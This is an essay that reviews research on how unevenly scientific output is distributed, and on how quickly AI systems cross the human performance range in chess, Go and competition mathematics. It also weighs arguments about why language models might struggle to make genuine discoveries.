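A count of papers is a crude measure of discovery. Emil Abderhalden, the most prolific chemist in Lotka's data, had 346 papers, but his best-known finding was a class of "defensive enzymes" that turned out not to exist.

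### Shockley's eight factors

The physicist William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and later promoted eugenics, tried to explain the inequality in researchers' output. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he found that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in how fast they run a mile or speak.

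William Shockley suggested that a researcher has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper: find a good problem, be able to work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop, write it up adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper and persist with revisions. If p₁ to p₈ are a person's chances of clearing each hurdle, their output is proportional to the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p₈. Someone 50% better than average on every factor then produces 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6 times as much as the average person, while an advantage of 10% on every factor roughly doubles output.

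The model also explains the shape of the distribution. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Output should therefore follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of very productive people. Zener (1968) refined this by giving each factor an upper limit and spreading people evenly below it, which reproduced the departures of Shockley's data from the log-normal curve. With eight such factors, someone at 50% of the limit on each produces 0.4% of the maximum output, while someone at 90% produces 43%. Zener (1970) reported that the same formula fitted Lotka's counts and those of 1,539 clinical chemists.

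According to 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), researchers often can't tell a power law such as Lotka's from a log-normal distribution with the data they have, though the log-normal usually seems to fit better. The choice matters little here because both distributions have a few people far ahead of the rest.

For AI, the more important consequence is that one weak factor makes the whole product small. In *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, the ecologist Brian McGill applies this point to human careers, advising scientists to be fairly good at every step rather than brilliant at some and terrible at others. A system that was ten times as good as a typical scientist at seven of the steps, but almost never found a good problem, would produce almost nothing on its own. It could still be very useful to a scientist who supplied the problems.

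It is less clear that the factors are abilities. Readers of McGill's article raised the Matthew effect, the tendency of early success to attract money, students and credit, which can produce a similar distribution among people of equal talent. Schwartz goes further in *Research Productivity and Publication Output*, arguing that intellectual traits, education, institutional support and available time do little to explain who publishes more. If the critics are right, a fifty-fold difference in output may come from a much smaller difference in ability, and an AI system with the ability of an ordinary scientist would be closer to the best scientists than publication counts suggest.

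### Do the few or the many move science forward?

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote in 1930 that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of mediocre people. If he was right, a million copies of an AI system as good as an average scientist would speed up science enormously. If progress instead depends on a small elite, the copies might add many papers but few discoveries.

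In 1972 the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole named this claim the Ortega hypothesis and tested it on physicists' citations. They found that physicists drew mostly on the work of a small, eminent group, and suggested that physics might advance just as quickly with far fewer physicists.

The Coles' test assumes that scientists cite the work that influences them. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts later checked a set of papers on the history of genetics and found references for only about 30% of the influences they could identify in the text. Scientists tend to use routine measurements and improvements to instruments without citing them, so the Coles' method probably undercounts the contributions of the many average scientists.

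Lutz Bornmann and colleagues repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in 2010, across the life, health, physical and social sciences. Highly cited papers cited highly cited work more than moderately cited papers did, which is again evidence for the importance of the elite. But the objection about uncredited influence applies to this study too, and famous papers may attract citations because they are famous.

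Deaths provide a better test, because they remove a leading scientist for reasons mostly unrelated to the state of the field. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found in 2010 that when an eminent life scientist died unexpectedly, their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and stayed lower. In a later study of 452 such deaths, Azoulay's team found that scientists who had not worked with the star then published about 8% more in the star's field, and that these additional papers were unusually likely to be highly cited. The best scientists seem to raise the output of people around them but also to keep others out of the field, and a field that loses one recovers better than the Coles' account would suggest.

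### Being second-best

The dispute partly depends on what kind of work people have in mind. In routine work, the total is the sum of what each person does, so one outstanding person makes little difference to it. If 20 radiologists share a hospital's scans and one works twice as fast as the others, the hospital gets through 5% more scans than it would with 20 ordinary radiologists.

With an open problem, the first correct solution counts and a second-best attempt may be worth nothing. Suppose each of 1,000 ordinary mathematicians has a one-in-a-million chance of solving some problem this year, and one outstanding mathematician has a one-in-a-hundred chance. Together, the thousand have about a one-in-a-thousand chance, a tenth of the outstanding mathematician's. Even this overstates the group's chance, because it treats their attempts as independent when they could all fail for lack of the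 same idea.

This overstates what the world would lose without its best people, since someone else often makes the same discovery soon afterwards. Darwin and Wallace independently arrived at natural selection, and Einstein thought special relativity was ripe for discovery in 1905. A discoverer's contribution is therefore how much sooner the result came, perhaps a few years for special relativity and probably much longer for general relativity.

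An AI system can also make many attempts at a problem more easily than a person can. Only one has to succeed if a verifier can identify it, but without a verifier, the quality of each attempt matters more.

### From the village idiot to Einstein

If the top matters so much, we need to know how long AI takes to get there from the level of an ordinary expert. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued in 2008 that a village idiot and Einstein are almost the same point on a scale of intelligence that also includes mice, chimpanzees and minds far beyond ours. He argued that people misjudge this scale by picturing the idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, used a similar picture in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

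The biological argument is that all human brains have nearly the same design, and that evolution needed far longer to get from a mouse to a chimpanzee than to produce the differences among people. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 Slate Star Codex essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes what this could mean for AI. If AI reached a mouse's level in 2020 and a chimpanzee's in 2030, it might reach an average person's on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's the next day.

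The claim that AI will pass through the human range quickly doesn't follow from the claim that there is a great deal of room above the best humans. A small part of the scale can still take a long time to cross if progress there is difficult, and Yudkowsky's picture shows only distances.

### Chess, Go and other histories

Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, looked at how long machines had actually taken. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, pointed out that chess programs spent about four decades beating gradually better players. Her group later collected several cases:

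| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best human, 2017 | Over 30 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | About level with the champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| StarCraft | Recent learner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | About 20 |
| Detecting diabetic retinopathy | Just below specialists, 1996 | About level with specialists, 2016 | 20 |
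| ImageNet (sorting photographs) | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

The endpoints vary in quality. Chess has the best ones, because the Elo system rates people and programs on one scale, where a 400-point lead means an expected score of about ten to one. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a 1957 program rated about 800 and ends in 2006 with Rybka, rated 2902. But even for chess, AI Impacts could not find the source of the 1957 rating. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) has only informed guesses about the early programs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies mainly on Wikipedia, and its endpoint is a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of illness.

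The StarCraft table in Korzekwa (2020) labels the endpoint "superhuman", but the evidence is a win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over one professional, ranked about 13th on the circuit. On this evidence, AI had not finished crossing the range by that date.

Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* says AI took about ten years to cross that range, though the dates it gives are 20 years apart. A 1996 program detected 88% of cases and correctly cleared 84% of healthy eyes, compared with specialists' averages of 82% and 95%. Google's 2016 program achieved 97.5% and 93% in the laboratory. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a later trial of seven algorithms on images from 23,724 American veterans. Most did no better than human graders, and the weakest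 detected only 51% of cases.

Image classification is the main exception. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) estimates that AI took three years to go from an untrained person's accuracy to a trained person's, after taking more than 14 years to reach the untrained level. Other fields have less data. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that researchers compare some programs only with experts, so nobody knows when those programs passed beginners.

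According to AI Impacts, a professional chess player is rated about 2200, and the highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen's, is 2882. This 682-point gap is a third of the range from beginner to champion. At their average rate of improvement, 43 points a year, chess programs would take about 16 years to close it.

These histories are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than they first appear. His argument is about brains, but most of the distance between a chess beginner and Garry Kasparov probably comes from training rather than talent. If everybody studied chess as hard as Kasparov did, the range of human skill would be much narrower, and programs would have crossed it in less time.

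Years are also a poor measure of this distance, because progress depends on how fast the inputs grow. Grace estimates that a chess program gains 30–60 Elo points each time its hardware doubles. At 60 points per doubling, gaining about 2,100 points takes 35 doublings, or 52 years if hardware doubles every 18 months. Chess programs actually took 49 years. The computing power used to train leading language models has doubled roughly every six months, and at that rate the same 35 doublings would have taken under 18 years.

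Grace gave reasons why general AI might cross the human range faster than chess programs did. She very roughly estimated that doubling the size of a human brain would add 300 Elo points, at least five times what a chess program gains from doubled hardware. An AI whose methods scaled like a brain could therefore cross the range faster. She based the estimate on correlations, including the one between brain size and intelligence, and considered each of them questionable.

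### Why the human range might be wide

Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and found Grace's data convincing too, so he went looking for an explanation that could accommodate both.

Alexander took the first explanation from Grace. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and many of them affect the brain. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, even if the machine is hard to improve. Similarly, people could differ widely in ability even if it is hard to surpass the best of them. He thought this explained why people vary, but not why the variation should be large compared with the gap between a mouse and a person.

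Another possibility is that brains are built for things other than chess. Someone who can only play Minecraft on a powerful computer might build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it would be extremely slow. Perhaps most people play chess in a similar way, while masters use more of the brain's computing power. Alexander himself raised driving as an objection. It uses vision and movement, which brains are built for, yet in 2017 self-driving cars still seemed to him stuck between the worst human drivers and the best.

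A third explanation is that a machine's ability varies within a task. It may be far better than any person at some parts and far worse at others, with an average somewhere in the human range. Alexander accepted that this happens but found it suspicious that the average landed within the human range so often. One of his readers had a good answer, which is that people only compare humans with machines on tasks where both have a chance, and not on tasks like adding up spreadsheets.

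Finally, the human range may really be enormous. Alexander imagines a scale with a mouse at 10, a chimpanzee at 20, a village idiot at 50, an average person at 100 and Einstein at 200. An AI that gained points steadily would spend most of its development within the human range. Less comfortingly, he also reasons that if evolution moved so far beyond chimpanzees in so short a time, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, so progress might not stay steady.

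For language models, the third explanation seems the most useful. GPT-5 was far better at planning chemical syntheses than at reading NMR spectra, so it had no single position between an average chemist and the best one.

### Language models and competition mathematics

The argument resumed in 2025, when an X user called the village-idiot chart completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance. He added that it still accounted for less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1.

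Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, responded that he had long considered the chart the most obvious case of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being badly wrong about AI. When another reader asked for evidence, Shlegeris decided he had been careless. The original essay was about how much room there is above human intelligence, and recent models had not refuted that. Yudkowsky told him he didn't need to retract anything, because the mistake really was about the time.

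Competition mathematics is a good field to check this in, because one benchmark has scores for both an ordinary and an exceptional person. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a set of school competition problems, in 2021. A computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics got about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Language models then scored as follows:

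- **March 2021:** about 7% for the best model that Hendrycks's team tested.
- **June 2022:** 50% for Google's Minerva, above the PhD student.
- **September 2024:** 95% for OpenAI's o1, above the gold medallist, on a 500-problem subset.

The crossing took a little over two years. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard on that year's Olympiad problems, although several teenagers scored higher. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had eluded every mathematician, and Claude contributed most of the crucial steps. This was about four and a half years after AI passed the PhD student.

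Both views were poor forecasts for mathematics. Grace's board games would suggest decades, and Alexander's illustration of Yudkowsky's argument used a single day. Yudkowsky's revised figure of about five years is close, though he gave it after seeing most of the progress. The human scores come from one person each, MATH problems may have leaked into later models' training data, and a mathematician chose the approach for the Riemann proof. None of these problems is large enough to change the estimate from four years to forty. But mathematics has unusually good verifiers and has attracted heavy investment, so it may well be among the fastest fields.

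### Which population does a percentile refer to?

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed terms for describing these distances. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks people can. The scheme grades how well a system performs and, separately, whether it does so on a narrow task or a wide range of tasks. The performance levels are percentiles of "skilled adults", and Lotka's law gives a sense of how unequal the steps between them are.

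| Level | Required performance | Papers by an author at that rank |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | None |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | 1 |
| Expert | 90th percentile | 6 |
| Virtuoso | 99th percentile | About 60 |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | More than 346, the most in Lotka's data |

In 2023, Morris's team rated ChatGPT as Emerging among general systems. Among narrow systems, they rated AlphaGo as Virtuoso and AlphaFold as Superhuman, because AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any scientist can.

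"Levels of AGI" defines skilled adults as people who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would compare a system only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. This works reasonably well for writing, but in research the result depends on who counts as skilled. If everyone with a mathematics degree counts, the median person cannot follow a typical paper in number theory, and a Competent system, one that matches the median, would be no help to a number theorist. If only 5,000 active number theorists count, a Competent system would be a capable colleague, and a Virtuoso would rank with the best 50 people in the world.

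The human experts that a machine is ranked against also change over time. AI Impacts thinks Carlsen's record chess rating is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs to learn from, so a machine that doesn't improve can lose rank as people learn from it.

Even when a system is compared with the narrowest population, its percentile doesn't show whether it can solve a problem that no one has solved. The 50 best number theorists have all failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so a system could be a Virtuoso and have no prospect of proving it. Everyone scores zero on an open problem, so a percentile can't distinguish a system close to a solution from one with no workable approach.

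## Why a system that answers well might not discover

Test scores can't show whether a model is close to solving an open problem, so people who doubt that it is have mostly argued from how models learn. Five arguments recur. Most date from 2023 to 2025, when language models had made few discoveries, and some are less convincing now. They also differ in how permanent the obstacle would be, from what developers currently reward, which could change, to a skill that no training could teach.

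### Wolf's straight-A students

Thomas Wolf, in *The Einstein AI model* (March 2025), drew on his own career. Before he co-founded the AI company Hugging Face, he had been a straight-A student who could guess what examiners were going to ask. As a PhD student he was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher, unable to invent anything that wasn't in a book except minor variations on known theories. He thinks AI companies are building students like him:

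1. Breakthroughs come from people who ask questions nobody else has asked and doubt what everyone accepts, as Copernicus did.
2. Developers reward models for answering questions that already have answers, and for being agreeable assistants.
3. Models become good at what developers reward.
4. On current trends, therefore, AI will be "a country of yes-men on servers" and won't produce scientific revolutions.

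The phrase parodies one from Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in October 2024 that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could bring the next 50–100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5–10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". The 5–10 years begin only when "powerful AI" exists, which he defines as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies.

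His estimate rests on the claim that about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as genome sequencing, accounts for more than half of progress in biology. He thinks a lot more talented researchers could make such discoveries at ten times the rate. The same few people make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at once. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and some have to follow others.

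Wolf accepts much of this, including that one or two paradigm shifts a year account for most of the progress that matters. But he denies that current training leads to the system Amodei assumes. Amodei doesn't argue that it does, because he sets aside the question of how and when powerful AI will arrive.

Both men use the gene-editing method CRISPR as an example. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but showed only in 2007 that they belonged to a bacterial immune system. Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and their colleagues turned it into an editing tool five years later. Both men wrongly say that biologists had known about the immune system since the 1980s and took 25 years to see another use for it. Most of the delay was spent waiting for experiments, so CRISPR is weak evidence for a shortage of either daring questions or intelligence. Wolf also mentions that Einstein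 failed his first entrance exam for the ETH in Zurich, but Einstein was 16, about two years younger than usual, and did very well in mathematics and physics.

Premise 2 is only partly true. Developers train assistants to please users, but when they train a model on mathematics, a program typically rewards correct answers whether or not they agree with the textbooks. In 2026, AI systems helped disprove two long-standing conjectures, one about distances between points in the plane and one about polynomial maps, so such systems can evidently contradict what mathematicians have proposed.

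Wolf had anticipated this objection. In 2016, professional Go players thought move 37 by DeepMind's AlphaGo was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. Wolf still considers it a straight-A answer to a question defined by the rules of Go, and says the equivalent of an Einstein-level breakthrough would have been to invent Go. He also predicted that AI would soon produce a formal proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and said that wouldn't count either. By this standard, the Riemann proof doesn't refute him, because Riemann had already asked the question. But the standard also excludes most of science. The blogger Andy Masley agrees that language models may never form radically new concepts, and points out that they could still create huge amounts of knowledge by combining existing concepts.

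Wolf suggests a test that could prove him wrong, which is to check whether a model starts generating the questions that led to a recent discovery missing from its training data. He describes the problem as one of incentives, which developers may yet find a way to change, so his argument implies a delay of unknown length before AI makes such discoveries.

### Probable statements and improbable discoveries

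A related argument is that in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, it learns to assign high probability to statements that resemble its training text. A discovery is missing from that text and often conflicts with it, so the model should seldom state one. In remarks reported in June 2025, Wolf said that in nearly all big cases of discovery or art, people want the most interesting result, not the most likely one (Fortune, 2025).

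Users can easily get improbable statements from a model, though, by raising a setting called temperature, which makes it choose unlikely words more often. In a March 2026 interview with Terence Tao on the Dwarkesh Podcast, host Dwarkesh Patel compared the astronomer Johannes Kepler to a language model running at high temperature. Kepler spent years trying to match the planets' orbits to the five Platonic solids and to musical harmonies. Along with the failed ideas, he produced his third law, which relates the length of a planet's year to its distance from the Sun and which helped Newton arrive at his law of gravity.

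Kepler could tell which ideas to keep because Tycho Brahe had left observations ten times as precise as any before them. Even so, as the mathematician Terence Tao pointed out, Kepler's third law rested on just six planets. Johann Bode later championed a different rule, for the spacing of the same planets. Uranus and the asteroid Ceres were then found where his rule predicted, but Neptune was far off. No one could have known from the fit to six planets which rule was a law of nature and which was a coincidence. Tao thinks AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, which leaves scientists to work out which ideas are laws and which are coincidences.

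### Facts that appear once

Recent theoretical work tries to quantify this mixture of true and false ideas. It starts from a method for estimating the missing mass, which is the probability that the next item you meet is one you have never seen. The statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953, building on Alan Turing's wartime work.

Suppose you have read ten statements about minerals. One fact appeared four times, another three times, and three others once each. If one of the ten statements were hidden at random, it would be new to someone who had read only the other nine if it were one of the three that appear once, which has a 30% chance. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that an eleventh statement will be new is therefore 30%. Facts that appear exactly once are called monofacts, and their share of all the statements read, here 30%, is the monofact rate.

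In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used the monofact rate to explain why language models state falsehoods. They assumed that each training document contains one true statement, that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that the training data give no hint about which unseen statements are true. They also needed the model to be well calibrated, meaning roughly that the probabilities it gives to groups of statements match how often those statements really occur. In the example, a calibrated model must give unseen statements a total probability of about 30%. It can't tell which of them are true, and nearly all are false, so about 30% of what it says unprompted will be false. Their precise result holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

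false share ≥ M − C − 3e^(−m)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/N)

Here M is the monofact rate, C is the model's calibration error, N is the number of training documents, and m measures how heavily false statements outnumber true ones. With a million documents and δ = 5%, the last term is about half a percentage point. With the example's ten documents, it is larger than 1, so the guarantee is useful only for large collections.

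The result fits arbitrary facts, such as the year a novel came out, which nobody can work out from a rule. It fails as a theory of science because, under the same assumptions, any learner's chance of stating a truth it hasn't seen is close to zero, so human scientists couldn't make discoveries either.

Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, drop the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They instead assume a frontier of candidate statements that existing evidence supports but does not settle, each with a probability between α and β of being true. Beyond the frontier are countless statements that are almost certainly false.

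A model that draws candidates from the frontier will make false claims along with discoveries. If each candidate's chance of being true is between α and β, the expected ratio of discoveries to false claims is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). At an even chance, the model makes an average of one false claim per discovery. At a 10% chance it makes nine, and at 1% it makes 99. Choosing only nearly certain candidates would improve the ratio, but those are the least adventurous.

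The monofact rate, M, also limits how much a model can discover. Let ρ be the share of the model's unseen statements that falls beyond the frontier, and C the calibration error. Leaving out small correction terms, the expected share of discoveries in the model's output lies between α(1 − ρ)(M − C) and β(M + C). With M = 30%, C = 0, α = 1%, β = 10% and ρ = 50%, the range is 0.15% to 3%. A higher monofact rate raises both limits, because a subject in which many facts have appeared only once probably has a lot left to find.

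Uzunoglu's team tested this by further training two small open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Google's gemma-3-12b, on datasets in which the share of monofacts ranged from zero to 100%. In materials science, the models had to give a crystal's exact formula from a list of chemical elements, some target properties and a description that left out the crystal's composition. A monofact in this task was a combination of elements that appeared in only one example in the training set. The test formulas first appeared in a public database after both models' original training data ended. In genomics, the models had to find the single edit that would give a 200-letter stretch of DNA a specified activity in three cell types.

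More monofacts meant more correct answers in both fields and for both models, whether they had one attempt or sixteen. Letting gpt-oss-20b reason for longer raised its scores without changing the trend. On held-out materials from the same period as the training data, false formulas increased along with correct ones, as the theory requires. When the team trained on the same materials examples three or five times, calibration got worse at high monofact rates and the benefit of monofacts disappeared. Monofacts from genomics did not improve materials discovery unless the model had also trained on materials.

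The control for more varied data leaves open another explanation for the effect. It fixed the number of examples at 10,000 and the number of element combinations at 5,000. With no monofacts, each combination has two examples. With 40% monofacts, 4,000 combinations have one example each and the other 1,000 have six each. Six formulas for the same elements may teach a model how formulas vary, so the gain may not come from the monofacts themselves.

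The models also rediscovered only entries that people had already added to a database, and the prompts listed the right elements. In Boden's terms, this was new to the model but not to history. Nobody knows how to measure α and β reliably for a real science. The theory also reveals little about mathematics, because a statement counts as already known if the training data determine its truth. On a strict reading, that covers every theorem that follows from published axioms, including the Riemann hypothesis.

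The informal argument from probability implies at most that discoveries will be delayed, since a good verifier can discard the false claims and keep the discoveries. Even without a verifier, the argument would fail if a model's new claims in a field such as cell biology proved true as often as those of good biologists. The tradeoff between making discoveries and avoiding false claims seems permanent, but it applies to people's guesses as much as to a model's.

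### Patel's puzzle

Patel had put a different objection to Amodei in 2023, in a question that Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) reprints:

1. Models have memorised nearly the whole of written human knowledge.
2. Even a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice new connections, such as a cure suggested by two conditions that share a symptom.
3. Models haven't made a single discovery in this way.
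4. So they lack something that a moderately intelligent person has.

The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes the blog, quipped in 2023 that models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but by February 2025 he was less sure. Around then, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski asked other researchers for any confirmed example of a new insight from a language model. He thought it plausible that some existed, while his colleague Cole Wyeth predicted that nobody would find one.

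Patel gives the human example of a man who noticed that magnesium deficiency affects the brain much as a migraine does, and suggested supplements. This was presumably Don Swanson, an information scientist who published the idea in 1988. But Swanson was deliberately looking for pairs of medical literatures that didn't cite each other, with the help of computer searches, so his case supports premise 2 less well than Patel supposes.

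Scott Alexander rejected the premise on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025. English speakers all know the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", but few notice that they share an old root meaning luck until they read it in a dictionary. Checking a connection is much easier than thinking of it. Patel objected that some people do think of such connections. The anthropologist David Anthony had used shared words for wheels, carts and horses to argue that the languages of Europe and India came from one group of people, about a decade before genetic evidence supported him. Alexander replied that Anthony was a genius who had thought about the subject for years. If so, the missing discoveries place models below the best experts, but not below a moderately intelligent person.

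Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, asked in the same conversation whether anyone had trained a model to make such connections, since learning to predict text barely rewards making them. Patel answered that a training environment for scientific discovery sounded very hard to build, which was a reason to expect a longer wait.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, proposed a mechanism. People's minds keep working when they aren't concentrating on anything, and ideas surface unbidden, whereas a model works only when it has a prompt. Gwern's remedy is a loop that runs in the background:

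1. Pick two stored facts at random.
2. Have a model look for a link between them that isn't obvious.
3. Have a critic model score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add anything good to the store, so that later rounds can build on it.

Each successful combination creates new pairs to try, so the supply need not run out. But Gwern guesses that background search might make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run, and few users would pay that much for an occasional insight.

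Random pairing could take far more tokens. A million facts make about 500 billion pairs. At 1,000 tokens per pair, that is 500 trillion tokens, more than 30 times as many as Llama 3 had in its training data. If one pair in a million is valuable and the critic wrongly passes just 1% of the rest, the search finds up to 500,000 good ideas among 5 billion bad ones, or 10,000 bad ideas for each good one. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, who tried to build a loop like Gwern's, found that simply giving a model two ideas and asking for connections worked poorly with o3, GPT-4.1 and others. Alexander's explanation is that people have very good instincts about which combinations are worth thinking about.

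Premise 3 has since failed in mathematics. In the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Grant Sanderson*, Patel admitted to "totally moving the goalpost", because the disproof of the conjecture about distances looked like the kind of connection he had asked for. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gathered public records of discoveries for *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). It found that discoveries of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply and mathematical results somewhat, while optimisations had not sped up dramatically. Public records would miss discoveries that companies keep private.

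Patel's original example was medical. An AI would fully answer the puzzle if it matched an existing drug to a disease by reading papers, with no person suggesting either, and the drug then worked in a trial. The puzzle implies only a delay. Patel thinks that if models merely lack ordinary general intelligence, a model that acquires it will also have nearly all of human knowledge in memory, an advantage no person has ever had.

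### Choosing the problem

After conceding the point about connections, Patel proposed two harder tests: posing interesting problems and inventing concepts that create or unify fields. The reason to doubt that models will pass them is how they are trained. Developers improve a model's reasoning by scoring its attempts and making high-scoring behaviour more frequent, so they need a score soon after each attempt. But the value of a problem or concept may become clear only after decades, and it depends on what other people do with it, so developers have no answer key for teaching a model to choose well.

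Patel and Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, discussed the origins of group theory as an example. Mathematicians had formulas for solving equations up to the fourth degree and wanted one for the fifth. In the 1770s Joseph-Louis Lagrange began to study what happens to expressions when you swap their variables. Some, such as a + b + c + d, never change, while others take several values. Lagrange didn't solve the problem, but about fifty years later Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind exists, and Évariste Galois developed Lagrange's idea into the beginnings of group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. The French academy rejected Galois's papers, which were hard to follow and incomplete, and by Sanderson's account the idea took about a century to be widely accepted. Group theory later became important in physics and cryptography. A reward for settling the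 original question would have gone entirely to Abel, even though group theory grew out of Lagrange's work.

Better theories can make less accurate predictions at first. Tao told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Copernicus's circular orbits predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system, which astronomers had been adjusting for a millennium. A model that learned from accuracy alone would have preferred Ptolemy's system until Kepler. Tao added that an idea's success depends partly on what a society happens to adopt, as with counting in tens, so models may never learn to judge ideas by reinforcement, as they learn to solve narrower problems.

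However, human scientists face the same delay. They choose problems long before anyone knows how the choice will turn out, and some choose much better than others. They presumably learn from earlier signals, such as a supervisor's reaction or how similar ideas fared in the past. Models could learn from much of the same record. A developer could show a model papers from 1990 and reward it for picking the ones that later research built on. This would probably help, though it would partly teach the model to follow fashion and would help least with ideas that everyone rejects at first. The delay isn't always long, either. Sanderson notes that people recognised general relativity as a good theory right away.

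Models seem to have less difficulty generating ideas than judging them. *Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which research proposals written by models were rated more novel than those by human experts. But the models' proposals were less feasible and less varied, and models could not reliably evaluate their own ideas.

A fair test would mix AI's problems with those of good researchers, hide the source of each, and count how many had led to further work after several years. If AI's problems did as well, that would end the argument. Sanderson expects less tidy evidence, with mathematicians gradually starting to say that talking with a model helped them decide what to work on. Of all the arguments, Tao's suggestion comes closest to a permanent limit, but it covers only one training method, and a good enough substitute for history's judgment would make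 that limit temporary.

### Learning during a project

The last argument is that models can't build up the knowledge researchers gain from failing at a problem. Someone who has failed at a problem for six months usually knows a great deal about it that isn't in any paper, and major discoveries tend to need a long run of failures that changes how the researcher thinks. Developers fix a model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, when training ends, so nothing that happens during a project changes them. According to this argument, the model therefore stays close to its first guesses.

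Gwern compares these models to people with anterograde amnesia, who can't form new long-term memories, and knows of no such person who has produced a major novelty. New Savanna's *Dwarkesh's problems with LLMs* (2025) quotes a related complaint about ordinary work, from a June 2025 post by Patel, under the heading "They can't learn!". Patel blamed large companies' slow uptake of AI on the models' lack of basic abilities, not on stodgy managers. RAND's commentary from the same month also described little economic value from language models outside programming.

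The comparison with amnesia is imperfect. A person with severe amnesia may forget what they were doing within minutes, while leading models can keep hundreds of thousands of words of earlier work in context, and an agent can write notes to a file and read them later. A note about a failed approach may still be a poor substitute for the instincts a person gains from failing. But a model's parameters don't have to stay fixed. Gwern points out that dynamic evaluation, a long-standing technique, updates a model while it runs, and that developers don't use it in their products.

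Yu and colleagues put the learning in a statistical model separate from the language model. In each round, the language model proposes candidates, such as molecules or antibody sequences, and the statistical model predicts how well each will perform and how uncertain that prediction is. The system then tests the candidates that offer the best mix of predicted performance and information, and uses the results to update the statistical model for the next round. The second model is necessary because a language model's own probabilities are a poor guide to value. A language model may assign a molecule a high probability because it resembles familiar ones, which is little evidence that the molecule works.

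They compared this with a language model that could only reflect on its earlier results. On a task about training neural networks, their system reduced the error 2.4 times as much. After 200 evaluations, its antibodies had a binding energy 18% lower on average, where lower is better. In designing molecules with several good properties at once, it scored 62% higher on a measure of the trade-offs achieved. These are large gains from a fairly simple kind of memory, but the statistical model learns only how well designs score. A person still has to define what counts as good, and Yu and colleagues exclude discoveries for which nobody can yet specify the goal or how to measure it.

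The Riemann proof also counts against the strong form of the argument, since Claude's parameters presumably didn't change while it worked out the crucial steps. The proof isn't decisive, because Alpöge could carry lessons from one attempt to the next. A cleaner test would give the same long project to a fixed model with notes and to a model that updates its parameters, with no person helping either. The argument would be wrong if the fixed model did as well as the other for weeks. If it stopped making progress, that would still suggest a delay rather than a permanent limit, because developers can let a neural network keep learning. This is hard to engineer, since networks that train on new material tend to lose some of what they learned earlier, and a model that learns from its own attempts may also learn its own mistakes.

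## The test in mathematics

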